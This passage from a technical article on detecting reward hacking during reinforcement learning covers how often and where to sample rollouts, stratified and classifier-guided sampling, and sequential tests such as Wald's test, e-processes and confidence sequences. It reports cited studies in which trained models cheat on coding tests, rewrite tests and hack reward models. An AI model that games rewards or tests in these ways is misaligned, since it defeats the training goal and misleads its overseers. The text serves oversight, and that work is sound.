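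chance of missing the exploit ≈ exp(−sum of n_t × p_t)

The sum is the expected number of hits. The chance of seeing none is 37% when the sum is 1 and 5% when it is 3, which is the rule of three again.

Two reviewers can each read 600 rollouts from the running example. One reads all 600 at step 150. The other reads 60 at every 50th step, starting at step 50, and would reach 600 at step 500.

| By step | True rate | Miss with 600 at step 150 | Miss with 60 every 50 steps | Rollouts read under the spread plan |
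|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.1% | 55% | 90% | 180 |
| 200 | 0.2% | 55% | 79% | 240 |
| 250 | 0.5% | 55% | 60% | 300 |
| 300 | 1% | 55% | 33% | 360 |
| 350 | 2% | 55% | 9% | 420 |
| 400 | 4% | 55% | under 1% | 480 |

The single sample does better up to step 250. After that, the spread plan does better, even though it has used fewer rollouts, because its later rollouts come from a policy that cheats more often.

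A sample from a single checkpoint can still beat any spread plan if it is taken at the right step. Each rollout read at step t adds p_t to the expected number of hits, so reading every rollout at the step with the highest rate maximizes that number. Someone who must report by step 300 does best to read all 600 rollouts at that step, which leaves a 0.3% chance of a miss.

Following that advice requires knowing roughly when the exploit will grow. If the exploit starts at a rate ten times lower, it grows 150 steps later, and the sample at step 300 misses it 55% of the time. If it grows 300 steps earlier than expected, the sample will certainly find it, but by then half of the rollouts are exploits. The spread plan is far less sensitive to timing. Delaying the exploit by 150 steps delays its discovery by about 150 steps and leaves its rate when found almost unchanged.

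Deng and colleagues ran each of eight training recipes ten times, then used the median onset in five runs to predict the median in the other five. Even with this much information, the prediction was off by 24% on average. Their simulator, fitted to ten runs of a smaller model, cut the error to 11%.

In the running example, where half the rollouts are exploits at step 600, a 24% error is 141 steps, during which the odds of an exploit grow almost ninefold. If the exploit came that much later than expected, 600 rollouts at step 300 would miss it about half the time. With an 11% error, they would miss it 12% of the time. These are errors in the median, and any single run can have a larger error.

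Experience with earlier runs also doesn't transfer well when the recipe changes. In Deng and colleagues' experiments, generating more rollouts per prompt or training on easy problems first could make onset earlier. They suggest that an easy-first order leaves the hard problems until late in the run, and that correct solutions to these problems are too rare to compete much with the exploit. Reviewers could still use a forecast to decide when to read more, as long as they keep reading in the meantime.

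### How far apart to check

A workable spacing follows from how long the exploit takes to go from detectable to common. A single check of n rollouts has a 95% chance of at least one hit once the rate reaches 3/n. If c is the rate that developers want to catch the exploit by, the time available is

W = (logit(c) − logit(3/n)) / g

Checks no more than W steps apart guarantee that at least one falls inside this window.

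With c = 10% and the running example's growth, a check of 300 rollouts can detect the exploit once its rate reaches 1%. This gives a window of about 157 steps and an average of 1.9 rollouts read per step. A check of 80 can detect it only from 3.75%, which shortens the window to 68 steps but lowers the average to 1.2 rollouts per step. Smaller, more frequent checks therefore require fewer rollouts here, up to a point. With fewer than about 30 rollouts, a check isn't reliable until after the rate has passed 10%, so there is no window.

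This rule treats each check as if it had to find the exploit alone. Epidemiologists who look for new plant diseases have a formula that also counts the earlier checks. Mastin, van den Bosch and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the hidden costs of imperfect detection for early detection surveillance*, consider inspectors who examine N plants every Δ days while an infection grows exponentially. Each inspection recognizes an infected plant with probability s, and an infection becomes detectable only after a lag of λ days. With training steps in place of days, the 95th percentile of the rate at first detection is

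p_95 = 3 × g × e^(gλ) × Δ / (s × N)

Inspectors find the infection before it passes this level in 95 cases out of 100. For 60 rollouts every 50 steps, with perfect recognition and no lag, the formula gives 3.8%. The formula treats sampling as continuous, so it is slightly inaccurate for checks this far apart. In the table above, the chance of detection passes 95% at step 400, when the rate is 4.4%.

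Solving for N/Δ gives the reading speed needed to meet a target. To catch the running example's exploit by 10%, reviewers need to read about 0.46 rollouts per step, or roughly one from every second step, for a total of 276 over 600 steps. If they recognize only half of the hits, they need to read twice as many.

Speed affects the result more than anything else in the formula. At 0.23 per step, the speed of "midnight", meeting the same target takes nearly 7 rollouts per step. Even a 300-rollout check has a window of only 10 steps, so an exploit could go from undetectable to dominant between two checkpoints saved 25 steps apart. Reviewers would have to use the training logs, which cover every step.

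The lag term describes infected plants that don't yet show symptoms, but slow review of samples has the same effect. If training continues for 100 steps while reviewers work through a sample, the odds of the exploit are 4.6 times higher by the time they report it.

Mastin and colleagues used the formula to decide when a faster test is worth paying for, using the example of *Phytophthora ramorum*, a pathogen of rhododendrons and larches in Britain. Inspecting a shrub by eye cost £10, caught 65% of infections and worked from about 14 days after infection. A rapid test cost £16, caught 53% and worked from about 3 days. For the same level of protection, the rapid test was 1.9 times as expensive. The disease spreads by only 0.33% per day, so detecting it 11 days earlier helped little. At a growth rate of about 6% per day, the two methods would have cost the same.

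The exploits in Prime Intellect's runs grew by 6% or more per step, so delays do far more harm there than in the running example. Even in the running example, where growth is slower, a quick reading that catches half of the hits can be better than a careful one that catches 90% but takes 50 steps longer. The quick reading needs 1.8 times as many rollouts to make up for the hits it misses, but the exploit's odds more than double in those 50 steps.

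So far the checks have been evenly spaced. In the running example, even spacing is likely to find the exploit earlier than logarithmic spacing (steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512), which someone might choose because policies often change fastest at the start. With 60 rollouts at each of the ten logarithmic checks, there is a two-thirds chance of missing the exploit at every check up to step 256. The next check is at step 512, when the rate is 21%. Ten even checks, one every 60 steps, have a 91% chance of finding the exploit by step 360, when the rate is 2.5%.

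Logarithmic spacing would have suited the runs in *From Rebound to Remedy* because the failed attempts and the quiet spell were both over by about step 25, and checking only every 50th step would have missed them.

Growth-matched spacing puts the checks at equal intervals of expected growth instead of equal numbers of steps. The two spacings are the same when g is constant. But developers often lower the learning rate, which scales each update, during a run. Deng and colleagues lowered it along a cosine curve. If growth is proportional to the learning rate, a 600-step run with that schedule has 82% of its growth in the first half, and eight of ten growth-matched checks would fall there. Checks late in such a run can safely be further apart.

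Growth-matched spacing is the best of these when g is roughly known. Otherwise, a safer default is to space checks evenly based on the fastest plausible growth, perhaps with a few extra checks in the first steps.

### Raising and relaxing inspection

A fixed schedule does not adjust to what reviewers find. In 1943, Harold Dodge published a rule for adjusting inspection on a factory production line to recent results. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) describes the basic version, CSP-1. The inspector examines every unit until i units in a row are free of defects, then examines only a fraction f of the units. When the inspector finds a defect, full inspection resumes.

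SQC Online's *Switching Between Screening and Sampling According to CSP-1* notes that the procedure also works on a sequence of batches, where it is called skip-lot sampling. That version is closer to training, where each checkpoint produces a batch of rollouts. Reviewers can't read every rollout, so "full inspection" has to mean reading a larger sample.

Suppose reviewers read 300 rollouts at every 50th step, drop to 30 after three checks in a row with no exploit, and return to 300 after any check that finds one. In the running example, the first three checks all find no exploit 60% of the time. When that happens, the 30-rollout checks that follow have a 92% chance of finding the exploit by step 400, when its rate is 4.4%.

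By that point the reviewers have read 1,050 rollouts, 900 of them in the first 150 steps, when there was almost nothing to find. The steady plan of 60 per check uses 480 rollouts by the same step and is less likely to miss the exploit. Heavy reading at the start helps mainly when an exploit is already common before the run begins.

The rule makes more sense for a production line. Derman, Johns and Lieberman (1959) define a process as being in statistical control if every item has the same probability of being defective and the items are independent. Then a string of good items is evidence that future items will be good too. An exploit that becomes more frequent violates the first condition, and rollouts from the same prompt can violate the second.

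Derman and colleagues also worked out limits that some of these plans guarantee, without assuming control, on the average share of defective units that leave the factory. This guarantee relies on inspectors removing the defects they find. It doesn't carry over to training, because the update has usually already reinforced an exploit by the time a reviewer finds it in the logs.

The idea of reading more after a hit and less after a clean stretch does carry over. But for an exploit that can grow, even the lighter reading must not fall below the speed that p_95 requires, however many clean checks came before. Reading 30 rollouts every 50 steps, or 0.6 per step, just about meets the 10% target in the running example.

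Even a healthy policy can keep reviewers on heavy checks. If it shows the behavior in 0.1% of rollouts, reviewers need between five and six heavy checks on average before they can reduce checking. Later variants of Dodge's plan deal with this. *Standard Practice for Single- and Multi-Level Continuous Sampling* includes CSP-2, which doesn't return to full inspection at the first defect, and CSP-F, which allows shorter clean stretches when the production run is short. Multi-level plans move up or down one step at a time, which avoids sudden jumps in workload. Stopping rules address how much evidence should trigger a move.

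### Choosing which rollouts to read

All the plans above draw rollouts at random within a checkpoint. Reviewers can often find more by choosing which rollouts to examine, as long as they record how they chose.

The simplest way to spread samples is to divide the rollouts into groups, or *strata*, and sample each one separately. Environments are natural strata because an exploit may work in one and not in another. In *Countdown-Code*, cheating rates differed even between two sets of programming problems. All the trained models cheated less on LeetCode, the harder set, than on HumanEval. The highest rate on LeetCode was 14%, for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The researchers think harder problems are also harder to cheat on.

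Suppose one of a run's 21 environments supplies 1% of the rollouts and has an exploit rate of 30%. The overall rate is then 0.3%, and reviewers who read a random sample of 300 rollouts miss the exploit 41% of the time. If they read 14 rollouts from each environment instead, 294 in all, they miss it 0.7% of the time.

Taking equal samples from each environment overrepresents the small ones, so the raw fraction of hits no longer estimates the overall rate. Reviewers can correct this by multiplying each environment's rate by that environment's share of all rollouts and adding up the results. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) used this method to study instructions about human oversight in files written for AI agents. Its categories ranged from 5,266 to about 247,000 distinct pieces of text, so a simple random sample would have contained almost nothing from the rarest. The researchers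 drew roughly equal numbers from each category and reweighted them to match the full collection.

It is also useful to divide the rollouts by reward. An exploit spreads because it scores well, so exploits should be more common among high-scoring rollouts. If 30% of honest attempts pass and every exploit passes, an exploit rate of 1% overall becomes 3.3% among passing rollouts. On harder tasks, where only 5% of honest attempts pass, the same 1% becomes 17%.

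The correction counts each hit as one divided by its rollout's chance of selection, so it works for any scheme in which those chances are known. Suppose a batch of 8,192 rollouts contains 2,500 that pass, and reviewers read 240 of those and 60 of the failing ones. Each hit among the passing rollouts then counts as about 10 hits, and each hit among the failing ones as about 95.

The 60 failing rollouts are worth reading because they can give the earliest warning. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, a reviewer who read only high-scoring rollouts would have missed most of the early, failed attempts at test rewriting.

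A classifier can narrow the search further by scoring how likely each rollout is to be a hit. Internet platforms use this approach to measure how much of their content breaks the rules. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) tested it on online comments, 4.1% of which were toxic. Estimating that share to within 20% of its value took 2,247 labels with random sampling, but only a few hundred with strata formed from classifier scores. A simple classifier that used only individual words helped, and a pretrained language model helped much more.

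In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), the classifier's risk score affects only which items the researchers sample and never serves as a label. The weights then remove the bias that this selection introduces, so a poor classifier makes the estimate noisier but leaves it correct on average. This holds only if every item has some chance of selection.

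OpenAI has built a tool of this kind called LASER, short for Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively. It uses logistic classifiers and reasoning models to find the conversations most worth evaluating. The classifiers are simple and need little compute, and they work on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text. In a recursive scheme, the reasoning model can label a first sample of conversations. A classifier trained on those labels can then score the rest, and the next sample can draw mostly from the conversations with high scores. Each round would reduce the compute needed to find behaviors similar to those already found.

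An unfamiliar exploit may get a low score, so reviewers need to take a substantial share of their sample from the low-scoring stratum. But if they read 250 rollouts from the top 1% of scores and 50 from the rest, a single hit among the 50 raises the estimated overall rate by about 2 percentage points, because those 50 represent 99% of all rollouts. Such a hit is a reason to read more from that stratum before drawing conclusions.

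(Reviewers can also change the model that generates the rollouts. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* did so with a less safe variant of the model, a form of importance sampling.)

### The same prompts at every checkpoint

Training batches contain different tasks at each step, so the measured rate could rise just because the later tasks were easier to exploit. Reviewers can rule this out by keeping a set of *probe prompts* out of training and giving the same set to every checkpoint.

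Fixed prompts also allow a paired comparison, which can detect smaller changes. Suppose 10 of 200 probes produce a hit at one checkpoint and 18 do at a later one. If these were two independent samples, 5% and 9% would be too close to tell apart confidently. But suppose the 18 hits came from the original 10 prompts and 8 new ones. If the policy hadn't changed, a prompt that switched would be equally likely to switch in either direction, so the chance of all 8 switching toward the exploit would be 1 in 256.

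Pairing helps because some prompts lead to an exploit more often than others, and comparing each prompt with itself removes that variation. If hits fell on prompts at random each time, the same totals would involve many switches in both directions, and pairing would not help.

In *When RLHF Fails*, Abahana (2026) compared checkpoints prompt by prompt in a small experiment with models about the size of GPT-2. A reward model trained to imitate human preferences supplied the training reward. Two larger language models acted as judges and rated each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 10. For each of 64 prompts, Abahana recorded which scores rose or fell between successive evaluated checkpoints. A change from one checkpoint to the next counted as reward hacking on a prompt if the training reward rose while the first judge's rating fell.

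Of 1,920 such transitions, 127 met the definition. The highest share, 37 of 256, came from a version of PPO (proximal policy optimization, a common reinforcement learning algorithm) without the usual penalty for drifting from the original model.

The checkpoint averages often differed from the results for individual prompts. In 3 of 12 training settings, the averages never showed the reward rising while the rating fell, although some prompts did. In one run, both averages improved between steps 200 and 500, but 9 of the 64 prompts met the definition of hacking. Hacking also recurred on the same prompts, with 38 meeting the definition more than once.

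The definition of hacking counts changes of any size in the relevant directions. Models' answers vary somewhat each time, as do a judge's ratings, so some prompts will show a higher reward and a lower rating by chance. The opposite pattern, a lower reward and a higher rating, occurred 122 times, almost as often as the 127 cases of hacking, so much of what Abahana counted may be noise. Requiring changes of at least 0.2 points reduced the 127 cases to 86. Sampling several answers per prompt at each checkpoint would give a firmer result.

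Abahana also tested whether information from before a transition could predict hacking. A logistic model used the earlier scores, the length and variety of the answer, and how far the policy had drifted. It caught 79% of the cases in the test data, and 17% of the transitions it flagged were real cases, compared with 6.6% of all transitions. Reading only the flagged transitions would therefore find about two and a half times as many cases per hour as reading transitions at random. Because the same prompts and runs appeared in both the training and test data, the model may do worse on a new run. Abahana recommends using it to choose what to review, not to certify a checkpoint.

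A probe set also has to resemble the tasks that matter. OpenAI measured how often its deployed models showed unwanted behaviors on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. These rates predicted the rates in its production traffic surprisingly well, for behaviors whose frequencies spanned four orders of magnitude. With 100,000 samples, OpenAI had a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a behavior with a true rate of about 0.003%. Training exploits may transfer less well, because they often depend on a loophole in one environment. Such an exploit can't appear in a probe without that loophole, so developers need probes from every environment they train on.

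## Sequential tests that can stop at any time

Reviewers who check a run every 50 steps and halt it as soon as a check looks bad risk a false alarm at every check. A 5% risk at each check can add up to nearly 50% over a run.

### Peeking

Suppose a healthy policy shows the behavior in 0.1% of rollouts, and reviewers raise an alarm if any of 50 rollouts shows it. One check gives a false alarm with probability 1 − 0.999^50, or 4.9%. Twelve checks of 50 rollouts each, one every 50 steps, give at least one false alarm with probability 1 − 0.999^600, or 45%.

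Each separate check also wastes evidence by ignoring the rollouts read before it. Reviewers can instead pool all the rollouts they have read and retest the total at each checkpoint, which statisticians call *peeking*. False alarms still build up, but more slowly, because successive tests share most of their data and tend to give the same result. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson showed that ten unadjusted looks at accumulating data raise a 5% false-alarm rate to nearly 20%. Ten tests on separate data would raise it to 40%. *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* found rates above 8% with two looks and 11% with four.

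Peeking, or checking whether results are significant before deciding whether to collect more data, is common. In an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists, 56% admitted to it (cited in Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022, *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*).

### Error budgets

Medical researchers have long dealt with peeking by planning their looks at the data in advance and dividing the allowed error among those looks. These *group-sequential* methods usually use p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the *null hypothesis* is true. Here the null hypothesis is that nothing is wrong, for example that the rate is at most 0.1%.

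In McPherson's example, requiring a p-value below 1.07% at each of ten looks brings the overall false-alarm rate back to 5%. Splitting the 5% evenly would allow only 0.5% per look, but the looks share data, so the threshold can be less strict. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* compares three ways to divide the allowed false-alarm rate over five looks.

| Method | Threshold at the early looks | Threshold at the last look |
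|---|---|---|
| Pocock | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Peto | 0.1% | 5% |
| O'Brien–Fleming | very strict at first, then looser | about 4% |

Pocock's method makes it easiest to stop early, but the number of looks must be fixed in advance, which is awkward if developers might extend a run. More recent methods, called alpha-spending functions, let the timing of looks vary by tying how much of the false-positive budget has been used to the fraction of the planned data collected so far.

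In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) applied Pocock's method to benchmark scores of 206 vision-language models. Stopping once a score was known to within 2.5 percentage points reduced the evaluation needed by 80%. They suggest using the method to screen the hundreds or thousands of candidate models that a training project can produce.

A margin of 2.5 percentage points is too wide for an exploit with a rate of 1%. The method also assumes that the test statistic follows a normal distribution, which is a poor approximation for rare behaviors. At a rate of 0.1%, a batch of 100 rollouts contains an average of 0.1 hits.

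### Wald's probability ratio test

Abraham Wald developed a test for wartime quality control that updates after every observation. His *sequential probability ratio test* compares two specific rates, here 0.1% and 1%. After each rollout, reviewers multiply the evidence by the probability of what they saw at 1%, divided by its probability at 0.1%:

- For a hit, the factor is 0.01/0.001 = 10.
- For a clean rollout, the factor is 0.99/0.999 ≈ 0.991.

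The evidence starts at 1. If α is the allowed probability of a false alarm and β the allowed probability of a miss, reviewers stop and accept the high rate when the evidence reaches (1 − β)/α. They accept the low rate when it falls to β/(1 − α). *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (2026) uses the same boundaries to test how often a computer system's behavior has a given property. When α and β are both 5%, the boundaries are 19 and 1/19.

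Adding logarithms is easier. Each hit adds ln 10 (about 2.303), each clean rollout subtracts about 0.00905, and the boundaries are ±2.944. Dividing 2.944 by 0.00905 gives 325.4, so 326 clean rollouts in a row are enough to accept the low rate. Each hit cancels out about 254 clean rollouts.

| Hits so far | Accept 1% if the latest hit came by rollout | Accept 0.1% at rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | not possible | 326 |
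| 1 | not possible | 581 |
| 2 | 185 | 837 |
| 3 | 440 | 1,092 |
| 4 | 696 | 1,348 |

Wald's boundaries are slightly off because a hit usually carries the evidence well past 19. Working through the possible sequences of hits gives the test's actual performance:

| True rate | Average rollouts read | Chance of accepting 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 415 | 2.3% |
| 0.4% | 530 | 46% |
| 1% | 247 | 95% |

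A fixed-size test with similar error rates requires 628 rollouts and raises an alarm if three or more are hits. Wald's test needs 34% fewer rollouts on average if the policy is healthy and 61% fewer if the rate is 1%. At a true rate of 5%, two hits are usually enough for Wald's test to raise an alarm, after about 40 rollouts.

In 1948 Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no test with error rates at least as low as those of the sequential probability ratio test needs fewer observations on average when the true rate is either of the two being tested. Their proof assumes that the observations are independent and all have the same probability of being a hit.

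The guarantee doesn't cover true rates between the two being tested. At 0.4%, the test is about equally likely to accept either one, and about one test in eight is still undecided after 950 rollouts. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* suggests that medical trials rarely used the test because it might never end when the truth lies between the two rates. With independent rollouts it does end eventually, and reviewers can set a maximum sample size, though this raises the error rates somewhat.

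### What accepting the low rate means

In the running example, the rate at step 150 is exactly 0.1%. Reviewers who run the whole test on that checkpoint correctly accept the low rate about 98% of the time. By step 300 the rate has risen to 1%, but the test has already ended.

If the same test is spread over several checkpoints, its conclusion can already be wrong when it accepts. Suppose reviewers have read 320 clean rollouts from healthy checkpoints when the rate jumps to 1%. Because those rollouts from earlier policies still count, the test needs only six more clean ones to accept the low rate, and at 1% the chance of getting them is 94%.

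*Many Steps into One* (2026) proves a related limit for AI agents that reuse stored reasoning after audits have found it reliable. That reliability can change without warning. If an audit is likely enough in each period between changes, no certificate can be safe in every period unless something reveals when changes happen. A certificate can still be safe for decisions based on evidence collected after the change.

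The paper's example is a probability ratio test that compares reliabilities of 95% and 50% and never restarts. Earlier successes can leave the test one success short of approval. If the reliability then drops to 50%, the next audit has an even chance of leading to approval.

### Evidence as a bet

A betting example helps explain why an alarm can remain valid when the rate changes. A bettor starts with 1 unit of money and stakes all of it on every rollout. A hit multiplies the money by 10 and a clean rollout multiplies it by 0.991, so the bettor's wealth always equals the evidence in Wald's test.

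If the rate is p, the average multiplier is

10p + 0.991(1 − p) ≈ 0.991 + 9.009p

When the behavior rate p is 0.1%, the bettor's wealth is multiplied by 1 on average at each rollout, so the bet is fair. At lower rates the bettor loses money on average, and at 1% the bettor gains about 8% per rollout on average. A large increase in the bettor's wealth is therefore evidence that the rate has exceeded 0.1%.

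Ramdas and colleagues describe a general theory built on such bets. An *e-value* is a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. An *e-process* is a running measure that is an e-value whenever someone decides to stop, as long as the decision uses only data already observed. The bettor's wealth is an e-process for the null hypothesis that the rate is at most 0.1%.

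*Ville's inequality* limits how often an e-process can give a false alarm. If the null hypothesis is true, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. For α = 5%, the threshold is 20.

To prove this, suppose the bettor quits on reaching 20, or after n rollouts otherwise. No bet is favorable, so average wealth at quitting is at most 1. Wealth is at least 20 if the bettor reached 20 and at least 0 otherwise, so the average is at least 20 times the probability of reaching 20. That probability is therefore at most 1/20. This holds for every n, so it also holds when there is no limit on the number of rollouts.

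The proof only requires each bet to be fair or unfavorable given what has already happened. The rate can therefore rise, fall or jump between checkpoints, and the bound still holds if the rate never exceeds 0.1%. In the running example, the rate grows tenfold over the first 150 steps but stays within that limit, so the chance of an alarm in that time is at most 5%, however many rollouts reviewers read and however often they look.

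An alarm is evidence that the rate exceeded 0.1% at some point. It doesn't show when, or whether the rate is still that high.

Reviewers are free to read more after a hit, skip a checkpoint or change their schedule halfway through. But they can't switch to reading only high-reward rollouts and keep the same bet. Exploits are more common there, so the bet could make money on a healthy policy. Reviewers need to use a limit for the group they actually read, or correct for the selection. (Linked rollouts from the same prompt can also make a bet unfair.)

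### Choosing the bet

Ramdas and colleagues explain that when a test compares two specific rates and the higher one is true, the logarithm of the ratio Wald used grows faster on average than that of any other valid bet. A bettor who expects a rate of 1% gains about 0.014 in log wealth per rollout when the rate is 1%.

If the policy cheats less than about 0.39% of the time, the same bet loses money in the long run. A policy that cheats 0.3% of the time breaks the 0.1% limit but would probably never set off the alarm. A bet designed for 0.3% multiplies the money staked by 3 after a hit and by 0.998 after a clean rollout. It would eventually detect this policy, but would need about 2,300 rollouts on average because 0.3% is hard to tell from 0.1%.

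Reviewers who don't know how high the rate might go can split the starting money between the two bets and add the results. A weighted average of e-processes is still an e-process if the weights are chosen beforehand. With an even split, the total is always at least half of what the better bet would have produced with all the starting money.

Reviewers can also set the next bet using the rate observed so far. This is valid, but the estimate should be slightly higher than the raw fraction of hits. After a clean start that fraction is zero, so a bet based on it would pay nothing for a hit, and the first exploit would permanently leave the bettor with no money.

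### The burden of early clean data

Wald's test stops when evidence for the low rate is strong. The e-process has no lower boundary, so its wealth can keep shrinking while the rate is low, and that wealth has to recover before the e-process can raise an alarm.

After 1,000 clean rollouts, the log evidence is about −9 and the bettor has roughly 0.0001 units left. Reaching 20 requires a log evidence of 3. Each hit adds 2.3, so this takes six hits in quick succession, compared with two for a fresh test.

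If the exploit then appears in a steady 1% of rollouts, the bettor needs about 640 more rollouts on average to get back to 1 unit. At 60 rollouts every 50 steps, that takes more than 500 steps.

The test makes up the lost evidence sooner when the exploit is growing. Suppose reviewers read 60 rollouts every 50 steps in the running example. A fresh e-process will probably have raised the alarm by step 400, when the rate is 4.4%. If the reviewers had first read 1,000 clean rollouts from earlier in the run, the alarm would probably come at step 450, when the rate is 9%. The delay is only one check, but the exploit's rate doubles in that time. A longer healthy period leaves more lost evidence to make up. Reviewers can avoid this by restarting the evidence, as change detectors do.

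### Confidence sequences

Developers often want a range for the rate as well as an alarm. A 95% *confidence sequence* gives a range after each observation, with at least a 95% chance that all the ranges contain the true value. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has that chance of containing the true value only if the sample size is fixed in advance.

The usual way to construct a confidence sequence is to run a separate bet against every possible rate and keep the rates whose bets have never reached 20 times their starting stake. This excludes the true rate only if the bet against it reaches that threshold, and by Ville's inequality the chance of that ever happening is at most 5%.

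The bet makes a great difference when hits are rare. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) samples answers to a prompt until it can tell whether the rate of bad answers is above or below a limit. After n answers, its range extends either side of the observed rate by

r = √( ln(2 log₂(2n)/δ) / (2n) )

where δ is the allowed error. With δ = 5% and 300 clean answers, r is about 9.9 percentage points. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 32,300 clean answers. The formula has to work for rates near 50%, where chance variation is largest, so it is very wasteful near zero.

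A suitable bet can do much better, matching the rule of three. A bettor testing a candidate rate p stakes everything on each rollout being clean, and each clean rollout multiplies the wealth by 1/(1 − p). After n clean rollouts the wealth is 1/(1 − p)^n, which reaches 20 when (1 − p)^n = 0.05. The rule of three comes from the same equation, so at a fixed checkpoint 300 clean rollouts still give an upper bound of 1%, no matter how often the reviewers looked.

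With this strategy, a single hit loses all the bettor's money. Betting half the money this way and the other half more cautiously lets the test continue after a hit. It raises the bound for a sample with no hits only to about 3.7/n, or 1.2% for 300 rollouts.

If the 300 rollouts come from several checkpoints, the bet tests whether the rate was at least p at every checkpoint sampled. Rejecting that hypothesis shows only that the rate was below p at one or more of them, so the bound may not hold for the latest checkpoint.

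### Evaluating models with fewer samples

Recent work on language models uses confidence sequences mainly to evaluate a fixed model with fewer samples. *CELEUS* (2026) draws from a fixed pool of test questions and favors those expected to be most informative. It estimates scores for the rest, then corrects those estimates using the questions it checked and their probabilities of being selected. It reached its target precision with 54–62% fewer evaluated samples than the methods it was compared with, and its confidence intervals stayed valid when the results were checked repeatedly.

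CELEUS widens its range when the target is the population the pool was drawn from rather than the pool itself. For a batch of 8,192 rollouts, moving from the fraction that cheated to the underlying rate p_t adds about 1.6 percentage points to each side, using half of a 5% error allowance, which is more than the 1% rate itself.

Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, also chose questions actively, using earlier models' records to predict which ones a new model would get right. Plain random sampling sometimes did better. Evidence accumulated more slowly when the predictions were poor. It also accumulated more slowly when some questions had a very low chance of selection, because the bettor then had to make smaller bets. Reviewers who use a classifier to choose rollouts could face the same problems when an exploit is unfamiliar.

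*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) uses Wald's test to check AI agents after changes to their prompts, tools or models, and reports 78% fewer trials. The verdict can be pass, fail or inconclusive, so a test that runs out of budget doesn't have to count as a pass.

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, came closer to monitoring a training run. They gave the same prompts to an original model and a changed one, scored the answers for toxicity, and trained a small neural network to bet on the difference. Each bet used a network trained only on earlier answers, which kept the test valid.

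They fine-tuned three models to remove their safety training, producing ten checkpoints of each. In the Llama 3 experiments, with up to 2,000 samples, the test detected even the checkpoints closest to the original almost 80% of the time. False alarms stayed below 5%. The test can also ignore differences smaller than a chosen tolerance, which is useful during training, when some change is expected.

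Each of those tests compared one changed checkpoint with the original. Reviewers who ran a new 5% test at every checkpoint would again accumulate false alarms. Carrying one bettor's wealth through all the checkpoints would keep the chance of any false alarm during the whole run to at most 5%, but wealth lost on early data could delay the detection of a later change.

### Audits that look for weak spots

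A reviewer who finds something odd in one environment will naturally read more from it. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) develops tests that allow this. The auditor chooses a subgroup of cases, draws a random case from it, scores the result and then decides where to look next.

The audit tests two opposing null hypotheses. One is that every subgroup above a minimum size performs well enough, and rejecting it means the system has a failure. The other is that the auditor's strategy will settle on failing subgroups within a set budget, and rejecting it means the system has passed this audit. The chance of a wrong verdict is at most 5%, even though the auditor chooses cases and decides when to stop during the audit.

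In one experiment, a language model extracted social and health information from clinical notes. It agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement in individual categories ranged from 58% to 100%. The required level was 83%. The auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories without advance information about which ones were weak.

Some of the tests reached a verdict after only about 20 cases, largely because failures were common. In a category with 58% agreement, errors occur 42% of the time against an allowed 17%, and the best bet grows to 20 times its starting value in about 17 cases on average, ignoring overshoot. The same calculation for an error rate of 1% against an allowed 0.1% gives about 213 cases.

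Declaring a pass early is harder. Zhou and colleagues proved that before the budget runs out, no valid test can pass a good system more often than it wrongly passes a failing one, because the auditor might still find the weak spot with the remaining cases. Likewise, clean rollouts up to step 200 can't show that a run continuing to step 600 will pass.

Whether a system passes also depends on how well the auditor searches. In a simulation, auditors following fixed plans often passed systems that had a failure because they rarely sampled the subgroup where it occurred. The best-performing test updated its estimate of the failure rate as it went and spread its bets over possible starting times, since the auditor might need a while to find the problem.

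### Tests within a single rollout

Several recent methods use the same mathematics to judge a single attempt while it is in progress. In *E-valuator*, Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026) score each action an agent takes and test whether the attempt will end in a correct answer. Their method can stop a failing attempt early, and on one dataset it recovered up to 90% of the agent's original accuracy using 80% of the tokens.

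*Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) uses bets to decide when a model can stop reasoning. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) samples answers to a prompt until one is clearly in the lead, so harder prompts get more samples. In both papers, the model isn't trained between observations.

The more elaborate tests aren't always better. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of E-valuator with a simple rule that raises an alarm when a safety score falls below a fixed threshold. On math problems, E-valuator caught more wrong answers, but the simple rule raised its alarms earlier, about halfway through the answer. One version of E-valuator also exceeded its false-alarm limit in some experiments.

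These tests limit false alarms per rollout, but reviewers of a training run need a limit for the whole run. A 5% false-alarm rate per rollout would allow about 49,000 false alarms among the 983,000 rollouts of Nemotron's main training stage. A test within each rollout can suggest which ones to read, but reviewers need a test that combines evidence from many rollouts and checkpoints to decide whether cheating has become more common.

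## Detecting the moment a rate begins to rise

An e-process loses wealth on clean rollouts, so a long period without exploits delays its alarm when one appears. Change detectors avoid most of this delay by allowing for a rise that began only recently.

In a *change-detection* problem, observations follow one distribution until an unknown time and another afterwards. The task is to raise an alarm soon after the change while rarely raising one before it. Here the observations are reviewed rollouts in training order, and the healthy rate, or *baseline*, is 0.1%.

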